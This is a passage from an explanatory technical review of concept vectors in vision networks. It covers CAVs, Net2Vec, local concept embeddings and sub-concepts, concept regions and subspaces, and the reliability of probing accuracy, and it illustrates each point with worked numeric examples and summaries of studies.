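The vector detects both kinds of wheel when 20% of the wheels are front-on, but misses the front-on ones when 5% are. For these activations, the change happens at about 12%.

The network is the same in both cases. The vector $(1, 1)$ gives side-on wheels a score of 5, front-on wheels 4 and the background 0, so a vector that scores the two kinds more evenly exists whatever the mix of example images. The failure comes from the example images and from a method that takes plain averages.

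Lowering the threshold would also help here, since even the narrower vector scores front-on wheels well above the background. But no threshold can accept all the wheels and reject something that scores higher than the front-on wheels. For example, if headlights give $(1.9, 0)$, the narrower vector scores them 7.3, above the front-on wheels. The vector $(1, 1)$ scores them only 1.9.

The layer can also be arranged so that no vector works. Let side-on wheels give $(6, 2)$, front-on wheels $(2, 6)$ and the background $(4, 4)$. The background now lies exactly halfway between the two kinds, so for any vector $v$,

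$$v \cdot (4, 4) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\, v \cdot (6, 2) + v \cdot (2, 6) \,\bigr] .$$

The background's score is the average of the two kinds' scores, so at least one kind of wheel scores no higher than the background. Better examples don't help, because even with equal numbers of both kinds, the difference of the means is $(0, 0)$. The cause here is how the layer represents wheels, although a later layer could still bring the two kinds together.

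*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) provides some evidence that this matters in practice. A concept's vector generally had more influence on a network's output when the concept's activations were more uniform. That fits the examples above, but it doesn't show whether the less uniform concepts consist of distinct kinds or are just more spread out.

### One vector per photograph

Mikriukov and colleagues looked for distinct kinds directly by fitting a separate vector to each photograph, rather than one to a whole collection, and checking whether the vectors formed groups.

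The fitting closely follows Net2Vec. It looks for the channel weights that maximise the agreement between the predicted mask $P$, rescaled to 100 by 100 pixels, and the true mask $c$:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \Bigl[\, \alpha\, c_p\, P_p + (1 - \alpha)(1 - c_p)(1 - P_p) \,\Bigr] ,$$

where $p$ runs over the $N$ pixels, $c_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the share of the picture that is background. If a car covers 5% of the picture, each of its pixels has a weight of 0.95 and each background pixel a weight of 0.05. The car as a whole then counts exactly as much as the background, so a small car doesn't get lost in the fit.

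Net2Vec adds up this agreement over all the photographs, so its vector has to separate any car from any background, while a local vector only has to separate the cars in one photograph from their surroundings.

Mikriukov and colleagues then clustered the local vectors. Their main method starts with every vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. This produces a tree, with single photographs at the bottom and one group of everything at the top. Cutting the tree at some height gives a set of groups. The average of the vectors in a group $Q$,

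$$v_Q = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{v \in Q} v ,$$

can then serve as a vector for that sub-concept and mark it in new photographs.

They applied this to two object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR) and four image classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN). DETR, ViT and SWIN use transformers. The photographs came from three datasets. COCO supplied 3,212 masks for 19 concepts, all of them people, vehicles or animals, and Pascal VOC supplied 2,147 masks for 20 concepts. The third dataset had 165 photographs of capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training.

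### Near cars, distant cars and surfers

The vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars in both detectors, but only the near and middle-distance groups appeared in the four classifiers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the distant group is missing because the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, where the object usually fills much of the picture, and because their deeper layers have coarse grids that lose small objects.

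Examples of people also formed groups by distance, as well as by activity, with small groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. "Truck" covered vehicles as different as vans, pickups and semi-trailers, so some of its vectors ended up among those for cars and buses.

To measure how much concepts overlap, the researchers clustered the vectors for all concepts together and calculated purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their group. On COCO, purity ranged from 0.22 in DETR's last encoder layer to 0.61 in SWIN's last tested layer, so at least 39% of vectors were in a group where another concept was more common. On Pascal VOC, which has simpler scenes, purity ranged from 0.25 to 0.72. More than 20% of a vector's immediate neighbours belonged to a different concept.

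These figures show that the vectors of different concepts overlap, not that any one concept splits into kinds. If cars formed three tight groups with no trucks in them, purity would still be 1. Some of the overlap also comes from photographs in which the same vehicle is labelled both "car" and "truck", which produces two nearly identical vectors with different labels.

The evidence for sub-concepts is therefore mainly the groups within a single concept. Mikriukov and colleagues also found several groups per concept with a second method, which reduces the vectors to two dimensions, fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to them, and chooses the number of clusters automatically. But reducing the dimensions distorts distances, and a mixture may use several clusters to cover one long or curved cloud of points.

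### Kinds of car or kinds of street?

A local vector describes the difference between an object and its surroundings, so it depends on both. Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat on a sofa, which a vector might separate from the sofa by combining "fluffy" with "not sofa". If a dog lies next to the cat, "fluffy" no longer distinguishes the cat from its surroundings. The vector would have to include "not dog" instead, so the same cat can have two quite different vectors.

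They regard this as useful for finding similar scenes. Searching with the vector of a cat next to a monitor found other cats next to monitors or laptops, and searching with a person on a surfboard found more water sports. But it weakens the case for sub-concepts, because the surfers may form a group either because the network represents surfers differently from other people or because they are all surrounded by water. Distance has the same problem, since a near car hides much of the street, while a distant one is a small patch among roads, buildings and other cars.

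One could separate these explanations by pasting the same car onto many backgrounds and fitting one vector to all the resulting pictures. Mikriukov and colleagues propose this as future work. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* uses both local vectors and random backgrounds, but it averages the local vectors into one per concept, so it can't show whether the groups would still appear with random backgrounds.

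The car groups also depend on a threshold that the researchers set by hand. A clustering tree can always be cut into three groups, even if the cars are spread evenly over all distances, so the near, middle and distant cars might be sections of one continuous range. If the activations change along a straight line over that range, one vector can work regardless of distance, just as it can regardless of size, and sub-concept vectors are unnecessary.

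Some of the differences between local vectors are probably accidental. ViT's layers have 768 channels but only 196 grid positions, so many different vectors could fit the same mask equally well. A linear model with more weights than positions to classify may well overfit, although Mikriukov and colleagues argue that linear models are too simple to do so.

The researchers' own noise test suggests that accidental details of a photograph can affect its vector, at least in some layers. They added noise to photographs, which doesn't change the kind of object shown, then fitted the vectors again and correlated them with the originals. In the DETR layer where they found the car groups, turning one pixel in a thousand black or white gave an average correlation of 0.74, and turning one in a hundred gave 0.40. Other layers and other types of noise usually gave higher values, and the researchers consider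 the vectors robust overall.

### Do several vectors work better than one?

If a single vector is a poor compromise between sub-concepts, giving each sub-concept its own vector should improve the masks a lot. Mikriukov and colleagues compared four options on COCO. The table shows the mean IoU in a deep layer and in the last layer tested. The results for sub-concept averages use the average that best suits each photograph.

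| Network | One Net2Vec vector | Best-matching sub-concept average | Average of all local vectors | The photograph's own local vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
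| ViT | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.63 / 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.33 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.55 |

In the deep layers, sub-concept averages beat Net2Vec in five of the six networks, though the gain is large only in SWIN. In the last layers, they are slightly better in three networks and worse in the three transformers. A single Net2Vec vector thus does about as well as a set of sub-concept vectors, even though the comparison favours the set, because an engineer with a new photograph would first have to work out which sub-concept it shows.

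The plain average of all local vectors does much worse than either. So averaging loses information, but Net2Vec searches for one vector that works on all the photographs at once instead of averaging finished vectors. In the two-channel example, one vector worked for both kinds of wheel.

Mikriukov and colleagues also argue from probability that global methods lose rare kinds. Suppose 10 of 100 photographs show a rare sub-concept, and each vector is fitted to a random sample of 10 photographs. The chance that a sample contains seven or more of the rare ones is less than one in a million. This is a good reason not to search for sub-concepts with random samples, but it doesn't show that a vector fitted to all 100 photographs fails on the rare ones. That depends on where the rare photographs' activations lie.

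A fairer test would be to fit a Net2Vec vector to each group and compare it with a vector fitted to all the groups together, using new photographs from that group. Schwalbe came close to this by fitting separate vectors to body parts of different sizes, but these had no clear advantage over the vector for all sizes.

Using several vectors also requires choosing how many. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) automates this choice by clustering a concept's examples several times, with a different number of groups each time, and keeping the version with the highest silhouette score. This score measures how much closer each example is to its own group than to the nearest other group. It requires at least two groups, so it can help choose between two kinds and ten but can't show that a concept has only one kind.

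### Street scenes without sub-concepts

A later study with local vectors found no sub-concepts at all. Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, examined networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. They trained the same type of network in three ways, using Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities:

- A denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise from a picture.
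- Barlow Twins learns to represent two altered versions of a picture in the same way.
- Relative patch location learns to tell which part of a picture a small piece comes from.

They then fitted local vectors for "road", "building", "vegetation", "car" and "person" in the network's deepest layer and clustered them. They also trained each network to label every pixel of a street scene, to see how useful the representations were.

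| Training | Silhouette score | Clustering error | Average IoU when labelling scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.73 | 0% | 0.46 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.54 | 15% | 0.42 |
| Patch location | 0.53 | 24% | 0.35 |
| None (random weights) | 0.43 | 51% | not given |

The networks that separated the concepts better also labelled the scenes better. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that concepts needn't overlap as much as Mikriukov and colleagues found. In the denoising network, each concept formed a single group. Paulke and colleagues report no distinct sub-concepts for any of the three methods.

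The set-up made sub-concepts hard to find, so this isn't a straightforward contradiction. The researchers shrank the pictures to 128 by 256 pixels and then shrank the masks further to fit the network's deepest grid, so many distant cars would have covered less than one cell. Street scenes also often show several cars at different distances, and a local vector is fitted to all the cars in its picture, so most vectors would mix near and distant cars even if the network represented them differently. Mikriukov and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest fitting a vector to each object, which would need more detailed labels.

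Neither study fitted local vectors to wheels or other parts of objects, so it is still unknown whether the wheels that Motzkus and colleagues sorted belong to distinct sub-concepts.

### Regions instead of directions

One way to represent a concept with several kinds is to use several vectors. Lee and colleagues list a few methods that instead replace the vector with a region or a subspace of the activation space.

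Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, start from the objection that a network has no reason to make concepts linearly separable. A classifier's last layer has to separate its classes with flat boundaries, but nobody trains it to do this for concepts such as "striped". Take a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and suppose their activations are these:

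| | Striped | Not striped |
|---|---|---|
| Big cats | Tiger (1, 1) | Lion (1, −1) |
| Grazing animals | Zebra (−1, −1) | Cow (−1, 1) |

A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can identify each one. But the two striped animals are in opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from the two plain ones. A vector for "striped" would therefore fail, even though the network distinguishes striped animals from plain ones.

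Crabbé and van der Schaar only require examples of the concept to lie close to other examples of it. They measure closeness with a function $\kappa$, such as

$$\kappa(a, a') = e^{-\gamma \|a - a'\|^2} ,$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. The concept density at a point $a$ is the average closeness to the examples with the concept minus the average closeness to those without it:

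$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{-}) .$$

This handles the wheels on opposite sides of the background. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and equal numbers of side-on and front-on wheels, the density is 0.36 at both kinds of wheel and −0.86 at the background. The mix of examples still matters. If only 5% of the wheels are front-on, the density at the front-on wheels falls to −0.09, and the region no longer includes them. A larger $\gamma$ would include them again, because the background would count as further away.

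Crabbé and van der Schaar use the closeness function in a support vector machine, which finds a curved boundary around the concept. They compared this with the straight boundary of a CAV on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, for concepts such as loops in digits and the colours of birds' wings. For each concept, they fitted the boundaries to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested them on 100 new examples. The curved boundary was substantially more accurate, especially in the deeper layers.

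They attribute the difference between layers to the number of dimensions. Early layers have so many that a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of examples. Deeper layers have fewer, so separation depends more on how the network has arranged the concept.

Another comparison is less convincing. For each class, Crabbé and van der Schaar counted how many pictures fell inside a concept's region, and compared this with the share that people had labelled with the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for the digits, 0.99 for the heartbeats and 0.86 for the birds. The correlations for the usual CAV score were only 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52, and the score also linked American crows with yellow wings. But the CAV score measures how often the concept's direction raises the network's score for the class, not how often the concept occurs. A concept can be common in a class without affecting the network's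 decision, so the two scores needn't agree. Counting the pictures on the concept's side of the CAV's flat boundary would have been a fairer comparison.

Some concepts need only a flat boundary. In the same paper, a network learned to predict deaths from prostate cancer using data on 171,942 men. Crabbé and van der Schaar looked in the network for the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. Flat boundaries identified these grades with 90 to 100% accuracy, even though the network had not received them as an input.

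Regions have drawbacks too. A curved boundary has no single direction, so adding the concept to a network's activations or removing it is harder than with a vector. A flexible classifier can also piece a concept together from information that the network itself never combines. Mikriukov and colleagues add that a region still has a sharp edge, which is a problem for overlapping concepts such as "car" and "truck".

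*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of region for DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. In this account, each patch of a picture is a sum of several mixtures. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. Each mixture lies between a few extreme examples, or archetypes, and a concept is the region around one archetype. Such a region resembles the psychologists' prototypes more than a vector does.

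Fel and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and support it with the model's architecture and the shape of its activations. They also found that straight directions work well in DINOv2. A dictionary of 32,000 directions, with only eight active per patch, reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

### Several dimensions for one concept

Replacing a single vector with a subspace is a smaller change. A subspace contains every vector you can make by scaling and adding a few vectors, so two non-parallel vectors give a plane. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept as a variable with several possible outcomes and looks for the subspace that represents it. For wheels, the outcomes could be "side-on", "front-on" and "no wheel".

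To see how this works, add a third channel for roads to the first wheel example. Side-on wheels give $(4, 1, 0)$, front-on wheels $(1, 3, 0)$ and roads $(0, 0, 5)$. The wheel subspace is the plane of the first two channels. To score an activation, we keep only the part that lies in this plane and measure its length:

| | Activation | Part in the plane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-on wheel | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1) | 4.1 |
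| Front-on wheel | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3) | 3.2 |
| Road | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The scores don't depend on the mix of examples, as long as both kinds were used to define the plane. But everything else in the plane also counts toward the score. A headlight at $(1.9, 0, 0)$ scores 1.9, and a much brighter one at $(5, 0, 0)$ would score higher than both wheels.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) finds such subspaces without concept labels. The method collects the activations at individual grid positions and groups those that can be built from one another by adding and scaling. For each group, it finds the main directions in which the activations vary and keeps as many as seem necessary to describe the group. A rare kind of wheel adds little to this variation, so this step could still drop it.

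The researchers tested the method on ten ImageNet classes. For one photograph of a police van, it found subspaces that seemed to stand for windows and markings, blue lights and tyres, among other things. They then removed the concepts from the photographs one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. When they forced the concepts to be perpendicular, the method found only one relevant concept per object. Without this restriction, accuracy fell faster than with two other methods that allow several relevant concepts.

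Vielhaben and colleagues also needed fewer subspaces than single directions to account for a given share of the network's decision, partly because one subspace can contain many directions. The experiment does not test whether a subspace for "tyre" covers more kinds of tyre than a single vector would.

The strongest argument for subspaces concerns properties that vary continuously, such as orientation. Suppose a wheel's activations move around a circle as the wheel turns:

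$$a(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta) .$$

All of these activations lie in a plane, but we need many directions to approximate them if we can use only one at a time. In the worst case, the nearest of four evenly spaced directions captures 71% of an activation's length, the nearest of eight captures 92%, and the nearest of sixteen captures 98%, but no finite number of directions covers the circle exactly.

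*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses this problem for sparse autoencoders, which build dictionaries of directions like the one for DINOv2. The usual design gives each dictionary entry a single direction. The paper proves that if a feature has several dimensions, adding more directions for it can keep improving the fit. One feature may therefore end up spread over many entries.

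This also complicates the search for sub-concepts. Eight vectors for "wheel" might represent eight kinds of wheel, or eight points on one circle. Showing the network photographs of a wheel at many closely spaced angles could distinguish the two cases. The activations should jump at certain angles if the network has distinct kinds, and change smoothly if the vectors lie on a circle.

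## Does high test accuracy show that a vector has captured the concept?

Researchers usually test a concept vector by how well it sorts new pictures by whether they contain the concept. These pictures normally come from the same collection as the training examples and have the same correlations. If most of the wheels in a collection are on roads, a vector that partly detects roads will do well on both the training and test pictures. Motzkus and colleagues chose their concepts by this kind of accuracy, but the accuracy of a concept activation vector (CAV) turned out to be a poor guide to where its attribution fell.

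### Why even perfect accuracy can mislead

A classifier can rely on roads even when wheels are easy to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves this for a layer in which some activations depend only on the concept and are enough to sort every picture correctly. A classifier trained to find the widest gap between the two classes, such as a support vector machine, still gives weight to other activations if they match the labels of the pictures closest to the boundary.

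Suppose one channel responds to wheels and another to roads. The classifier learns from the first four pictures below and labels a picture as containing a wheel if its score is above zero.

| Picture | Activations (wheel, road) | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wheel on a road | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Room, possibly with a wheel but without one | (−1, −0.5) | −1 | −1.25 |
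| Clear wheel in a room | (3, −1) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Road, clearly without a wheel | (−3, 1) | −3 | −2.5 |
| New picture: faint wheel, nothing like a road | (1, −3) | 1 | −0.5 |

Both vectors sort the first four pictures correctly. The distance from the boundary to the nearest picture is that picture's score divided by the vector's length, which gives 1 for the first vector and 1.12 for the second. Training the classifier therefore produces the second vector, which partly detects roads. This vector would sort every new picture like the first four correctly, and only a picture like the last one would reveal the problem.

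### A horse detector trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for the same problem in a real network by building vectors meant to be wrong. They first fitted an ordinary CAV for a concept such as "horse". Then they went through more pictures without horses and collected 50 that the CAV misclassified as horses. They trained a second classifier to tell these 50 from other pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse.

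Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested both classifiers on the same new pictures, half of which contained the concept. Averaged over 148 concepts, the ordinary CAVs were right 81% of the time and the deliberately wrong ones 74%. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". They conclude that much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

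But the similarity partly results from how they chose the 50 pictures. Suppose the original CAV detects only horses, but noise sometimes raises its score for a picture without a horse. The 50 mistakes are then pictures with a high score along the horse direction, and a classifier trained to recognise them will learn that direction again. The two vectors could be identical without any spurious correlation.

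The content of the misclassified pictures is therefore important. For "car", they suggested that the CAV associated cars with roads and buildings, which is a spurious correlation. The "dog" CAV seemed to respond to features of living animals, which is closer to an ordinary confusion between similar things. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also subtracted from the "car" CAV the part it shared with the deliberately wrong vector, then generated images that strongly activated each vector. Roads and vegetation were much less prominent in the image for the corrected vector.

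### Where in the picture the score comes from

To see what a vector responds to in a given picture, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divide the classifier's score among the positions of the grid. Position $(h, w)$ receives

$$\phi_{hw} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{k} v_{khw}\, a_{khw} ,$$

where $k$ runs over the channels and $b$ is the constant that shifts the boundary. These shares add up exactly to the score $v \cdot a + b$. Unlike the maps in the wheel study, they don't depend on what the network detected, so a low value can't mean merely that the network relied on something else.

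The CAV for "car" often responded to the lower part of cars, including the wheels and the road beneath them. A vector fitted to concept masks responded more evenly across the car, apparently to shiny metal. Neither corresponds very well to "car", because the first responds to parts that help distinguish pictures with cars from other pictures, and the second to a texture that fills the mask.

The CAV for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that this corner helps to show whether there is sky, and so whether the picture was taken outdoors. But a general sky detector should respond to the whole sky, so they suggest the network has special features at the edges of a picture, where its filters extend past the image. CAVs with one weight per channel relied on the corner much less.

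### Scores for new backgrounds, location and robustness

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to use alongside accuracy. The first, "hard accuracy", is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds they replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. The second works like the localisation score in the wheel study but uses the map above. It is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the concept, averaged over the test pictures.

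The third measures robustness to changes that leave the concept in place: mirroring the picture horizontally, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing its background. If such a change shifts the activations by $\Delta a_i$, the robustness of a vector of length 1 is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a_i|}{\|\Delta a_i\|} .$$

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine between the vector and the shift. Robustness is 1 if they are always perpendicular and 0 if they always lie along the same line.

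The table gives average results for vectors fitted to 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. The first number in each cell is for vectors with a separate weight at every position, and the second is for vectors with one weight per channel. The "mixed" vector averages the CAV and the mask-fitted vector, while the "joint" vector is fitted to labels and masks together.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Share on the concept | Robustness to mirroring | Robustness to new backgrounds |
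|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.989 / 0.995 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.983 / 0.993 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Fitted to masks | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.996 / 0.998 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.992 / 0.996 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
| Joint | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.994 / 0.996 | 0.961 / 0.956 |

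Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so on new backgrounds the CAV loses most of its advantage over guessing. The mask-fitted vectors have the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy. Someone who chose a method by ordinary accuracy would therefore pick one that does worse on new backgrounds than the mask-fitted vectors do.

A vector can have a hard accuracy of 0.55 and still detect the concept well. Suppose pictures with wheels score 3, other pictures score 1 and the threshold is 2. If the new backgrounds lower every score by 2.5, the classifier labels every picture "no wheel" and is right half the time, although every picture with a wheel still scores higher than every picture without one. A measure based on the order of the scores would distinguish this shift from a failure to detect the concept. The scores also cover the whole picture, so when the object is small, most of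 the activations come from the new background.

Robustness was high for all the methods and all four transformations, with no average below 0.90. But a vector can be highly robust in this sense without representing anything, because almost any two directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a random direction would have an average robustness of about 0.997, higher than nearly all the results in the table. The measure is useful for comparing vectors that already detect the concept.

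Using one weight per channel helped most with mirroring, cutting the CAV's remaining sensitivity from 0.011 to 0.005. This is expected, because such a vector does not depend on how the activations are arranged across the picture. That reason does not apply to colour, where the CAV's robustness fell slightly, from 0.982 to 0.980.

### What more example pictures change

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of example pictures, using from 10 to 250 with the concept and an equal number without it. CAVs and mask-fitted vectors became steadily more accurate with more examples. Pattern-CAVs were accurate with few examples but hardly improved with more. The CAV and the Pattern-CAV pointed in nearly the same direction with 10 examples but in clearly different directions by 50.

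This is probably because a single wheel in a workshop barely affects the averages behind a Pattern-CAV, whereas a classifier can change its boundary to classify that wheel correctly. Adding more street scenes to a set of street scenes therefore does little to improve a Pattern-CAV, and even a classifier needs some atypical examples to learn from.

Robustness generally improved with more examples, but it declined for Pattern-CAVs and the joint vectors. Their accuracy and share of attribution on the concept stayed about the same. With more examples, the Pattern-CAVs for different concepts also became more alike. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think these vectors increasingly point along directions in which the network's activations vary a lot, so a change to the picture affects them more. A random direction is almost perfectly robust, so the decline doesn't by itself show that the vectors got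 worse at representing their concepts.

There is also evidence that the vectors capture something real. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations along the "dog" vector, scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes. But several late layers, where classifiers tend to be most accurate, showed no clear effect for dogs. Choosing the most accurate layer could therefore give a worse vector.

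### Flips, crops and new viewpoints

A vector that is robust to mirroring and cropping can still miss wheels seen edge-on. Cropping changes the wheel's position and relative size in the picture, but only moving the camera around the wheel hides the spokes and brings the tread into view.

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested real changes of viewpoint. They used photographs of 15 kinds of object, such as sofas, toy cows and broccoli, taken at 15-degree intervals. For each of seven vision networks, they stored the activations and labels of small patches from some angles. They then used the 30 most similar stored patches to label each patch of a photograph from another angle, and compared the resulting masks with the true ones.

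| Network | IoU with stored views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | IoU with stored views at 0° only |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| DINO | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| TIPS | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The networks differ a lot in how well their activations carry over to new angles. DINOv3 loses only 4 points when the stored examples cover a single angle, while TIPS loses 20. All seven networks got worse as the angle from the stored view grew, with the steepest loss at the first steps.

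We can't apply these figures to concept vectors, because comparing a patch with many stored examples is much more flexible than using one direction. The angles are also measured from the first frame of each recording, so 0° isn't necessarily a front or side view. But it would be easy to adapt the design by fitting a vector to wheels at some angles and testing it at the others.

### Unseen combinations

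Testing one property at a time can still miss a failure. A vector might detect small wheels and edge-on wheels but miss wheels that are both. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested networks on combinations of object category and viewpoint. One of their datasets has 15,000 computer-generated street pictures of five car models, each seen from five ranges of angle, which gives 25 combinations. Size, lighting, background and partial obstruction also vary.

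Madan and colleagues set aside some combinations of car model and viewing angle for testing, so that each model and each range of angles appeared in exactly one of them. A network might train on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side. They increased the number of combinations in the training set while keeping the number of pictures the same. With more combinations, the networks did slightly worse on combinations they had trained on and much better on those they hadn't. The researchers checked that this wasn't simply because the training angles had come closer to the test angles.

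The same idea works for concept vectors and makes it harder to succeed by detecting the wrong thing. If the training set has wheels on roads, wheels in rooms and rooms without wheels, an empty road is a new combination, and a vector that partly detects roads may take it for a wheel. Whether it does depends on how the network arranges its activations. Here are two possible arrangements:

| Picture | Perpendicular arrangement | Slanted arrangement |
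|---|---|---|
| Room without a wheel | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Wheel in a room | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Empty road | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Wheel on a road | (2, 1) | (3.5, 1) |

In both arrangements, adding a wheel shifts the activations by $(2, 0)$. Adding a road shifts them by $(0, 1)$ in the perpendicular arrangement and by $(1.5, 1)$ in the slanted one. If the training set leaves out the empty road, a support vector machine finds the vector $(1, 0)$ in both cases, with a threshold of 1. The empty road then scores 0 in the perpendicular arrangement, below the threshold, and is correctly classified as having no wheel. In the slanted arrangement it scores 1.5, so the classifier wrongly labels it as having one.

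The slanted layer does have a good direction for wheels. The vector $(1, -1.5)$ gives both pictures with a wheel a score of 2 and both pictures without one a score of 0, and the classifier finds this direction if all four pictures are in the training set. So a failure on an unseen combination shows that the network's arrangement and the choice of example images together led the classifier to the wrong vector. The network may still have a general representation of wheels.

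### Why reliable success requires perpendicular directions

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that classifiers can succeed reliably only if the arrangement is perpendicular. They consider $k$ concepts, such as "wheel" and "road", that are each present or absent, which gives $2^k$ combinations. The network is fixed and has one set of activations $z_c$ for each combination $c$. A linear classifier for each concept learns from some of the combinations by gradient descent, the usual method. When the activations with the concept can be separated from those without it, training leads to the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, as with a support vector machine.

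The classifiers must get every combination of concepts right, including unseen ones, and must assign the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. The proof covers two kinds of training set: any choice of just over half the combinations, or one starting combination plus the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both kinds contain three of the four pictures.

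Under these conditions, the activations have to be a sum of one part per concept,

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} , \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \cdot (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) = 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j .$$

Here $u_{i,1}$ is the part for concept $i$ when it is present, and $u_{i,0}$ is the part when it is absent. The first equation means that adding a wheel shifts the activations by the same amount, whatever else is in the picture. The second means that the shifts for different concepts are perpendicular.

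The proof starts with a training set in which only one picture lacks a wheel. The boundary with the widest gap always has at least one picture from each group at the edge of the gap, where scores are exactly 1 or −1, so the picture without a wheel must score −1. Changing the starting combination can make any picture the only one in its group. The classifier has to be the same each time, so every combination with a wheel scores exactly 1 and every other combination exactly −1.

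The classifier's vector is parallel to the shortest line between the two groups. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must join two combinations that differ only in whether there is a wheel. The vector therefore determines the shift from one to the other, and because the vector never changes, adding a wheel has the same effect everywhere. Adding a road does not change the wheel score, which stays at 1 or −1, so the shift for "road" must be perpendicular to the wheel vector.

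Conversely, if the activations add up in this way and the shifts are perpendicular, the classifiers succeed. But even then, the Pattern-CAV partly represents roads if they are more common in the pictures with wheels than in the others.

Uselis and colleagues call the strict requirement of identical probabilities an idealisation and show that without it, classifiers can get every combination right even though the activations aren't additive. The theorem also covers only concepts with two possible values, so it doesn't directly apply to a wheel that gradually turns or shrinks.

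### How closely vision networks fit the condition

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing networks come, using the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They used three collections of pictures that cover many combinations of properties such as shape, size, colour, position and background. For each value of a property, such as "small", they averaged the activations of all pictures with that value. They then checked how much of the variation in the activations they could reproduce by adding these averages.

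Sums of separate properties accounted for about 40 to 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. These figures cover only the directions used by the property classifiers, after rescaling to stop a few strong directions from dominating. So the activations are partly sums of separate properties, but a large share of the variation depends on particular combinations of them.

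The directions for different properties had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these networks, would average about 0.03, so the property directions are close to perpendicular but more alike than chance would make them. Networks whose activations came closer to a sum also did better on unseen combinations, though something else about those networks could have caused both.

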